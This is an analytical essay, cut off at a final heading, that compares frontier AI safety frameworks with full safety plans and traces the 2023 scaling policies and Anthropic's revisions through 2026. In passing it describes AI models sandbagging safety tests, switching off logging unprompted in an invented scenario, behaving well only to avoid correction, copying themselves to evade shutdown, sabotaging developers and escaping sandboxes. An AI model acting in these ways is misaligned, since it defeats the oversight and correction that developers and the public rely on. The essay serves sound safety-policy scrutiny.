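# Why capability-threshold safety frameworks fall short of end-to-end safety plans

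## What a capability-threshold framework decides and what a full safety plan must add

A capability-threshold framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities its models might develop, commits to testing for them, and ties stronger safeguards to the test results. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls the same practice "responsible capability scaling". Developers assess the risks, set thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each threshold, and are prepared to pause if those measures are not in place.

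Critics accept that such a policy can tell a developer when to worry. They doubt that it amounts to a plan for building AI more capable than people and keeping it safe. Three frameworks are at the centre of the dispute:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, pairs four capability thresholds with the company's own plans and, in a separate column, with stricter recommendations to the whole industry.
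- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and the more severe Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for automated AI research, with a newer set of "Tracked" levels to catch significant risks earlier.

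OpenAI's framework text dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a new version.

### From threat model to decision

Developing a framework starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm, including who acts, what help the system gives them, and what happens next. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

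OpenAI puts a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, or to underperform on purpose in a safety test, in a separate group of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level. It says some of these risks need more study before they can meet the "measurable" requirement in that list, while others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against something else. OpenAI does ask that the safeguards on a High or Critical model hold up against any such tendency it discovers. Still, its framework sets no threshold for the risks that bear most directly on whether people can trust a model's behaviour.

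The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High level in biology is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. More generally, OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could open new ones. A framework's highest tier is the last threshold it defines, together with any safeguards attached to it. Anthropic's is the automated R&D threshold, for AI that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

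Developers then test whether a model has reached a threshold. Careless testing will underrate a model, because models refuse dangerous requests and perform better with good tools. The frameworks therefore call for "elicitation", which means removing the refusals, supplying the tools, and finding out what a determined misuser could get the model to do. METR found a commitment of this kind in seven of the twelve policies. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to be reached before the capability level itself. Neither company relies on scores alone. OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

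Developers proceed with a model that stays below every threshold on the grounds that it is not capable enough to cause the harm, which specialists call an inability argument. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its confidence in its models' safety had until then come from their limitations. Once a model crosses a threshold, the argument no longer holds, and developers have to rely on safeguards instead.

A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the risk from a model, in its training, its security or its use. A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask of it, and reserving some abilities for vetted customers. It guards against theft by protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anthropic calls its graded sets of such measures AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Other safeguards address alignment, which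 is whether a model reliably has the aims and restraint its developers intend. OpenAI lists several claims that a developer might rely on, including that the model cannot act on its own, that it applies human values consistently in new situations, and that people and other AI systems oversee it well enough to stop harm. A developer that relies on one of these claims still needs evidence that it is true.

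Then the company decides whether to go ahead, test further or strengthen the safeguards. Companies require safeguards at different stages. OpenAI requires safeguards against the relevant harm before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outside users. All three companies can also consider marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to the risk others already create. For example, OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

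The people who decide work for the developer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if marginal risk was a major part of the case for going ahead. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of that company's latest version, calls it an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

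*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim in its title with some justification, because OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisers and the company describes its detailed safeguards as illustrations rather than a definitive checklist. OpenAI may still apply safeguards, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone which ones it will apply.

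### An invented developer reaches its third level

Suppose a company called Larkspur fears that its models could help someone black out a city, so it writes a framework with three levels.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Explain known faults in grid software to a trained engineer | Ordinary usage rules and a log of suspicious requests |
| Operator | Guide an untrained person through a complete break-in at one utility | Refusals that hold up against outside testers; vetted access for grid defenders; weights secured against criminal gangs |
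| Strategist | Attack many grids at once on a one-line instruction, inventing new methods as defenders respond | (no entry) |

Larkspur tests every new model on 40 simulated break-ins at a replica control room. It has set an alert at 20, early enough to leave time to prepare.

One model completes 4 of the 40. Larkspur's experts judge that it could help only a trained engineer, so the ordinary rules are enough and the company releases it. Its successor completes 23, which triggers the alert, and after a month of closer study the experts conclude that it has reached Operator. Outside testers get past its refusals twice. Larkspur fixes the refusals, vets its customers, moves the weights to a more secure store and releases the model nine weeks late. So far the framework has worked well. Staff knew beforehand what to look for and what to build, and an outsider with a copy of the framework could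 check whether the company had followed it.

A year later, a new model completes 39. In two of the runs, it also switches off logging on the test machine without being asked. The experts agree that this is Strategist level, but the safeguards column for that level is empty.

They can still learn from the policy that the model is more dangerous than any Larkspur has prepared for, and that releasing it without the listed safeguards would break the rules, though one could argue that an empty list is already satisfied. If Larkspur had foreseen the difficulty and written "halt until we have specified safeguards" in the cell, they would have had a clear and useful instruction. This is a pause condition, a stated circumstance in which the developer must stop training or deployment.

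The framework's condition for resuming stopped work is weak because Larkspur can meet it just by specifying something. The people who write the specification will want to get back to work, and they will have a finished model and competitors close behind. The framework gives neither them nor outsiders a way to tell a good specification from a bad one.

Copying the Operator row and making every requirement stricter would not help much either. Refusals, vetting and secure storage keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. The two runs with the logging raise a worry about what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, and storing the weights more securely does not address that. The framework also contains nothing about whatever Larkspur builds after Strategist.

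Real frameworks leave some safeguards for future capability levels unspecified. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out this gap in all three of OpenAI's Critical thresholds. For each, OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any model reached those thresholds. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate the right measures for models beyond the current frontier, and may settle them only when a model reaches the level in question. Anthropic used to attach lists of controls to future levels but dropped them as "overly rigid". It now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make.

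These cells are incomplete to different degrees. OpenAI's includes a provision for stopping. Anthropic's includes a standard of proof for the automated R&D threshold, where a developer should argue strongly that nobody has trained dangerous goals into its models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But this standard is one of the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to meet regardless of what other developers do. Naming the claim to be proved is also much better than leaving the cell blank, but it still falls some way short of providing a method of proving it.

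### Gating a risk and planning a route

Larkspur has a risk-gating system, which allows or forbids the next step of development according to evidence about risk. OpenAI describes this practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it moves to public use.

An end-to-end safety plan is an account of how a developer will get safely from today's models to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Such a plan would need a method for alignment, which means giving a system the intended aims, and a way to check alignment that still works when the system understands the tests better than the testers do. It would also need to cover what the developer will do if AI reaches that level of capability before the alignment method is ready.

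At the gate, Larkspur decides whether it may release the Strategist model. A full safety plan would have to address harder questions: why the model switched off the logging, what change in training would stop it, and how anyone could distinguish a model that would no longer do this from one that has learned not to do it during tests.

A company with a strict capability-threshold framework but no full safety plan stops when it reaches a threshold. This is safe only as long as the company keeps to the framework and no other developer goes past that threshold. If a company has a good research plan but no framework, it may develop the dangerous capability before the research is finished. So even though frameworks are not full safety plans, they may still be good rules for when to stop.

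METR compared the twelve policies under nine headings, including thresholds, security of the weights, elicitation and accountability. Eight of the twelve had conditions for halting development, but no heading covers how a developer will achieve alignment. This only suggests that the policies omit it, since METR was collecting what they have in common and a single company might go further.

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing, meaning isolated computer environments, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This is a sensible way to run a gate, but it shows how much the gate depends on containment, which gets harder as models improve. OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

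### The critique in premises

Laid out in steps, the case against the frameworks runs as follows.

1. Leading developers are working towards systems more capable than any that their frameworks describe.
2. At the highest tier, the frameworks leave the safeguards open, or name a result to be shown without a known way of showing it.
3. The safeguards that the frameworks do spell out limit, watch and check a model. They do not explain how to give a system far more capable than people the aims its makers intend.
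4. No other published document from these developers supplies the missing explanation.
5. A framework, alone or together with documents it relies on, ought to contain that explanation before the developer reaches the highest tier.
6. Therefore the frameworks fall short of what they ought to contain, even if developers follow them to the letter.

The first four premises are factual, and readers can check them against what companies publish and do. The fifth is about what a framework ought to contain, so reading can't settle it.

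Some of the factual premises are better supported than others. The claim about open entries at the top has the best support, since the developers acknowledge them. The claim about alignment needs careful wording. Alignment is not missing from Anthropic's framework, for example, because the company plans systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, using methods that examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The critic can fairly say that assessing whether a model is aligned does not make it aligned. The claim that no other document fills the gap is the most vulnerable, because a single good research plan, published separately and tied to the framework, would refute it for the company concerned.

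The demand in the fifth premise has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a developer owes the public a worked-out technical solution in advance. Nobody has one, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which safeguards future systems will need. A critic who insists on the strong version is arguing that development should stop, which is a respectable but different position. In the weak version, a developer owes the public a description of the research route, the evidence that would count as success, and what happens if that evidence does not come. A developer could write all of that down today without knowing the solution.

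Defenders of the frameworks reply that nobody can sensibly specify safeguards for systems that don't exist yet, and that a developer who tries will commit to the wrong ones. In their view, a framework only needs to give warning in time, halt development at the threshold, and be extended as developers learn from each generation of models. They therefore consider it part of the design to leave a threshold's safeguards unspecified, as long as the developer must stop on reaching it.

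This incrementalist reply, which goes back to the first policies of 2023, accepts much of the factual case but rejects the demand. The policies' history gives it some support. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of that company's policy since May 2024. These revisions show that companies do change their policies. But the reply also depends on companies filling in the top row before a model reaches it and on the duty to stop surviving the revisions, and frequent revision doesn't show that either will happen.

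### Four questions for any framework

A safety plan should name the safeguards that apply at the highest tier, or at least give a standard that an outsider could use to judge them. Promising "adequate safeguards" is not enough, because people can agree on that phrase while disagreeing about which measures are needed.

Capability-threshold frameworks tend to specify what starts a pause better than what ends it. A company that pauses until it feels ready may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because it had solved the problem or because waiting had become expensive.

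A full safety plan must cover two separate tasks, achieving alignment and showing that it has been achieved. A developer may have something to offer on one and little on the other. The most demanding way to show alignment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI called such arguments an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which suggests it considered them far off.

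Developers' frameworks have the least to offer on systems beyond the last threshold, and the most direct statement about such systems so far came from outside any framework. Around the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence should surpass human abilities. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

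The two men argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went too far beyond what people can understand, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If they are right, an end-to-end plan would need to address both alignment and how capable a system anyone should build. Their proposal did not settle how its limits would be enforced or what role governments might play.

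## The first responsible scaling policies and the case for building them step by step

The incrementalist reply goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR asked each developer to state when its current protections would no longer be enough, so that it would have to stop until those protections improved.

METR illustrated the idea with a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't stop users from getting this help would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If it couldn't protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and stop building models with that ability until its security improved.

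METR also considered AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of AI that might. It thought that adequate protection against such systems would be extraordinarily hard and might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule. METR invented these frameworks but never claimed to know what protections the most dangerous systems would need. It proposed that a developer without adequate protections should stop, and a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

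They also allowed an exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue its work if it believed that its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

### What Anthropic specified in September 2023

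Anthropic (2023) had adopted version 1.0 of its policy a week earlier, on 19 September, with advice from ARC Evals. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged that, unlike the pathogens at the highest biosafety level, the AI systems that the higher ASLs were meant for did not yet exist. It compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it", because it would have to start acting on parts of the policy before it could reasonably write the others.

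| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic had written by September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | No safeguards needed |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, usage rules, refusal training |
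| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or act autonomously at a low level | Detailed security, testing and monitoring requirements |
| ASL-4 | Early guesses only | A sketch, with no commitment to its contents |
| Above ASL-4 | No definition attempted | Nothing |

Most of the detail concerned ASL-3 models. Before training one, Anthropic would secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. The company would use the model, even internally, only after world-class experts had spent many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

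For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each taking a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a working imitation of Anthropic's online service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that spread copies of an AI agent across poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to replace them.

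Anthropic would run its tests every three months and after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model shouldn't become dangerous between tests. If a test triggered before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If closer study then confirmed the danger, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. This condition for resuming is unusually concrete compared with those in later frameworks.

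Anthropic was much less sure about ASL-4. It guessed that such a model might be the main source of national security risk in a field like cyberattacks, or might be able to copy itself and evade shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. It also guessed that the protections would include an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe, and security that would make stealing the model prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from Anthropic's employees and the model itself. The company warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version.

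Instead of defining ASL-4, Anthropic made a promise, but worded it in two ways that committed it to different things. In the policy, it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests for them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In the accompanying announcement, it promised to write the ASL-4 "measures" before reaching ASL-3. Larkspur, the invented company with the empty safeguards cell, would have kept only the promise in the policy. It had described its Strategist level and could recognise a model that reached it, but it had not written the safeguards.

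Version 1.0 was stricter about competition than today's frameworks are. Anthropic assessed how much danger a model added to a world that already had search engines and textbooks. It did not count other companies' language models as part of that baseline, because a competitor's dangerous model did not make its own acceptable. Anthropic did foresee loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, after consulting governments.

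### The incrementalist defence

A month later, Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) gave the fullest argument for leaving the upper levels open. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disclosed that he had helped draft its policy. His argument depends on distinguishing capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought that developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, with careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's abilities, but that nobody knew how to run safety evaluations reliably.

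For weaker models, the gap doesn't matter much, since a developer can argue that they are incapable of serious harm. But once a model could take over from its human overseers if it tried, Hubinger wanted developers to pass an "understanding-based" evaluation. This would test whether they understood the model's inner workings well enough to rule out, for example, that it was behaving well only to avoid correction. Until someone invented such an evaluation, he wanted every policy to contain "an explicitly empty hole" where it would go.

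When commenters on his post asked for at least a draft, Hubinger replied that researchers had no measure of understanding that a developer couldn't easily game. A requirement written in 2023 would therefore measure the wrong thing, and companies could then satisfy it. This is a better argument than the usual one that the future is hard to predict, because a bad test can persuade people that somebody has solved the problem, while an empty cell at least makes it clear that nobody has.

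A developer could still write something useful. One commenter suggested that a policy could require an evaluation of understanding without specifying it, and let named outside sceptics decide whether a proposed evaluation was good enough. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design of these policies, wanted something similar. His *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) praised Anthropic's policy but asked for more clarity about ASL-4 or, if that was impossible, a more concrete process for deciding whether proposed safeguards were adequate. Neither suggestion requires anyone to know in advance which evaluation or safeguards would be good enough, so Hubinger's worry about gameable tests is a much weaker objection to them.

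The defenders also thought that people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what should trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, is a useful example because his own views were so far from the industry's. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon on roughly the current path. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause on more capable AI and on the hardware for training it, possibly for decades. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

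But most people did not share Karnofsky's views. Some thought the dangers were far off or absurd, and others thought researchers would deal with them in time. Karnofsky argued that all of them could accept a promise to stop if particular dangerous abilities appeared, since those who expected no such abilities would not expect to have to stop. People could agree on some conditions for a pause without ruling out others, and they could revise the list later. He feared that a campaign for an immediate halt might instead produce a partial one that was enforced only in some countries, or that limited large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving.

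Hubinger also argued that the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and that companies give up hypothetical future profits more readily than present ones. This is a good explanation of why companies would sign, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they will keep their word, because by the time the conditions apply, they would have to give up present profits.

Finally, the defenders expected company policies to become models for rules that bind everyone. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators would eventually draw on tested practices and hire the people who had run them. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with industries where most companies had accepted a standard and a reckless minority had not. Other companies did follow,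 and some laws now require such policies, so this part of the forecast has held up fairly well, although that doesn't show that the policies were strong.

None of these writers offered the policies as a substitute for law. METR edited its proposal in October 2023 to make that clear, after readers worried that it seemed to suggest otherwise. The edit did not fully answer another complaint from some of those readers. One of them wrote under Hubinger's post that policymakers would come away too optimistic. This commenter summarized the ASL-4 plan as asking people to trust that the company would work something out later, and to let it keep scaling in the meantime.

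### The objection from risk management

Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards and studying nuclear safety rules, objected that other dangerous industries already had a better method. They first decide how much risk is acceptable, then search systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and reduce the risk until it falls below the limit. He gave the example of American nuclear regulators, who require a reactor design to have a theoretical chance of core damage of no more than one in 10,000 per year.

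Anthropic's policy described abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but it gave no figure for the risk that would remain once those safeguards were in place, and it didn't explain why that risk was tolerable. Campos pointed to the security promised for ASL-3, under which, by Anthropic's own description, a determined state might still steal the weights. Readers would need to know roughly how large that risk was to judge whether it was acceptable.

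He also complained that the policies had no procedure for finding unforeseen dangers, even though the worst nuclear accidents had surprised engineers. He attacked METR's exception for developers whose rivals refuse to stop, which he called the "white knight clause". Every company believes it is more responsible than its competitors, so every company could invoke it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause.

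A defender who replied in the comments agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but argued that the important question was whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier or harder to get later. The defender expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated political opportunities, and thought Campos could disagree only by assuming that dangerous AI would arrive too quickly for anyone to revise the rules. Campos had argued that time was short, and he feared that governments would adopt the weak version because it appeared to involve no trade-off between safety and progress.

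METR had defended the exception for rivals in its original proposal. It argued that if only cautious developers stop, incautious ones will take over the frontier, and that a developer using the exception would at least have to admit to its employees, its board and the government that its work had become dangerous. This argument has some merit because such an admission would be damaging, but it would be much less damaging if several companies made it in the same month.

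The incrementalist defence explains why safeguards for future systems were missing, but not why Anthropic gave no estimate of the risk it was accepting with the safeguards it had specified. A defender might say that nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe as engineers calculate the chance of core damage in a reactor, and Campos agreed that people understand reactors far better than AI. His own figures came from an informal poll, which is weak evidence about extinction. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers around him for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers from above 1% up to 5%. He wanted independent experts to make such estimates using a public method, and a company could have commissioned that work in 2023 without knowing how to secure ASL-4.

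### The possibility that the current approach cannot be made safe

Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies under nine headings, including responsible capability scaling. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, reviewed the requests and the answers. He thought most of the requests were reasonable and none of the answers were close to adequate, although he ranked Anthropic's highest. He thought it was a good first step for companies to write down when they would pause.

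Soares mainly objected to a phrase in the government's request for research that would "identify and address" emerging risks. He thought it implied that companies would watch their language models for risky behaviour, correct it and move on to the next model. He thought it quite likely that the whole current way of building AI does not scale safely to superintelligence, and that people would need a very different and more transparent kind of system. In that case, there may be no fix, and the right response to the warning signs would be to abandon the approach. A policy designed around fixing problems and continuing makes that conclusion hard to reach.

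He asked what would happen if the tests raised an alarm and the leading companies announced that they couldn't proceed safely, while smaller groups were not far behind. He had seen little discussion of a plan for that situation. He also did not expect companies or regulators to be able to judge whether alignment research had succeeded, which is a serious problem for any policy that makes success the condition for resuming.

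Christiano had written that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a commenter found this wild. If alignment is extremely difficult, the commenter argued, even perfect tests would lead to a pause of only a few years, which might not be enough. Christiano replied that in that case, very good policies would in effect require a much longer pause. He had some sympathy with the view that more than 10% of the risk comes from cases where people would need to pursue the technology in a qualitatively different way. Even then, he thought, well-implemented policies might make some kinds of AI impractical, forcing developers to look for alternatives.

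He assumed that international regulation would deal with groups that refused to stop, with export controls on countries that stayed out. He also thought that years of experience with the dangerous systems would make everyone sceptical of a lone developer who claimed to have solved the problem. Hubinger similarly thought that the most likely way to get a permanent halt was through a scaling policy whose requirements were essentially impossible to meet.

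This answer is coherent and shows that a scaling policy need not assume that the current approach will work, but it relies entirely on the upper levels. A policy pushes developers off a dangerous path only if it includes a requirement that the path can't meet, and in 2023 that requirement had not been written. If companies later write one that their existing methods can meet, they will stay on the path that Soares wanted them to be able to leave. Christiano was open about how much he was assuming. His main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out, and his tenfold figure was for policies far better than any that existed.

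### Leaving a level blank and filling it in time

Defenders of the step-by-step approach claim that it was reasonable in 2023 to leave the safeguards for later levels unspecified, and that developers will specify them before they are needed. These two claims need separate support.

The claim about 2023 is fairly strong, since even some of the harshest commenters agreed that writing a good policy was an unsolved problem. The best objection came from a commenter who pointed out that lasting safety requirements are hard to write only if they must also let the company keep scaling. A developer could have put an extremely conservative rule in the empty cell and relaxed it only when outside reviewers found a compelling case for doing so. Anthropic partly did this by requiring itself to stop training if it approached a level before it was ready. Leaving the cell blank was therefore defensible as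 long as the policy required such a stop.

The prediction that developers will fill the blanks in time is much less secure, and the arguments for leaving them blank count against it. Hubinger left a blank because nobody knew how to test what a model would try to do. Karnofsky wrote that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come, and that even decades might not be enough. If so, there is little reason to expect the breakthroughs to arrive before the models that require them. Hubinger described researchers solving the problem by the time the requirement had to be written, but he offered this as one way that things could go well and said that he did not expect it by default.

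Timing is a problem even where the science is better understood. Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would need new research and several years of advance planning, but it promised only to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. If models went from ASL-3 to ASL-4 within a year, the company could keep that promise and still be years away from having the safeguards ready, so it would need a long pause to finish them.

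The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a developer training a model past one level before defining the next. Other evidence would be a developer defining the next level and writing tests for it but putting off the choice of safeguards until a model reached it, or lowering the requirements as its models approached them. Lowered requirements would be harder to detect as evidence, because the incrementalist method involves revision and version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to replace a test that proved too cautious. Outsiders would have to ask whether the company had learned that the danger was smaller than it thought, or only that the safeguard was harder to build.

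If nobody invents a reliable safety evaluation, and developers stop for years because they lack one, the policies will have worked as METR intended. The case for building them step by step fails if models reach the dangerous level before such an evaluation exists and developers continue anyway.

The main protection against that outcome was Anthropic's promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic could amend that promise with its own board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Christiano called this arrangement much better than nothing and asked for effective independent oversight. Anthropic has since withdrawn the promise, so whether the upper levels will be ready in time now depends on what developers choose to do as their models approach them.

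## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the safeguards it would not promise alone

If a developer's new model is about to cross a threshold and the safeguard its framework requires isn't ready, the developer can stop and wait, accept a weaker safeguard, move the threshold so the model no longer crosses it, or make its duty to stop depend on what competitors do. Only waiting leaves the framework unchanged, but the other options aren't always cheating, because a developer may honestly discover that it set a threshold too low or prepared for the wrong attacker.

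Since 2024, Anthropic has narrowed safeguards, moved thresholds and made its duty to stop depend on its competitors. It lists these changes, usually with reasons, in a changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could act autonomously at a low level. Version 2.0, of October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically to stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that such modest abilities did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic also dropped the fixed tests of version 1.0 and the sixfold safety margin, which it thought the science of evaluation could not yet support. From then on, its staff had to argue that a model was still far from each threshold. They also tested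 less often, since Anthropic had found that a three-month schedule left them too little time to improve the tests.

In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next level's evaluations by the time it built models at the current level. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in levels. A model could be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, which makes it unclear what "the next level" would be. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a stronger set of safeguards. This avoids having to define a next level, but it removes the deadline for writing evaluations. Anthropic could have kept a deadline without using levels by promising to write the evaluations for each threshold before any model came near it.

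In May 2025, Version 2.2 narrowed the security that ASL-3 requires. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It argued that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Anthropic's main worry about models that automate AI research was that they would sabotage the company from within, which protecting the weights does little to prevent.

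The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the possibility that a thief could publish the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded model at once. The timing is more awkward, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month and so narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the change because of the new threat analysis or because insiders are hard to stop.

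### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to stop

Anthropic retained its central promise throughout. Both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

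Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that promise. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic published a review of the old policy on the same day, and some of its findings were favourable. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. Anthropic also counted the spread of similar frameworks to other developers and into law as a success.

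Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed. Its models began passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it could hardly expect others to do the same on evidence that left its own staff unsure. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

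Anthropic also feared that a single company might find the safeguards for later levels impossible to build. It cited the example of Level 5, the highest grade on the research institute RAND's scale for the security of model weights. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers, and RAND had described it as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

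Anthropic deserves credit for refusing that option and for explaining itself. Its motive for version 2.2 was unclear, but it attributes the change in version 3.0 mostly to the safeguards being too hard for one company. It did not claim that models at the higher levels would be less dangerous than it had thought. In 2023, defenders of these frameworks expected developers to specify the upper levels as models approached them. By its own account, Anthropic approached those levels, found that it might not be able to meet the requirements alone, and withdrew its promise to stop before the promise took effect.

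### The argument from competition

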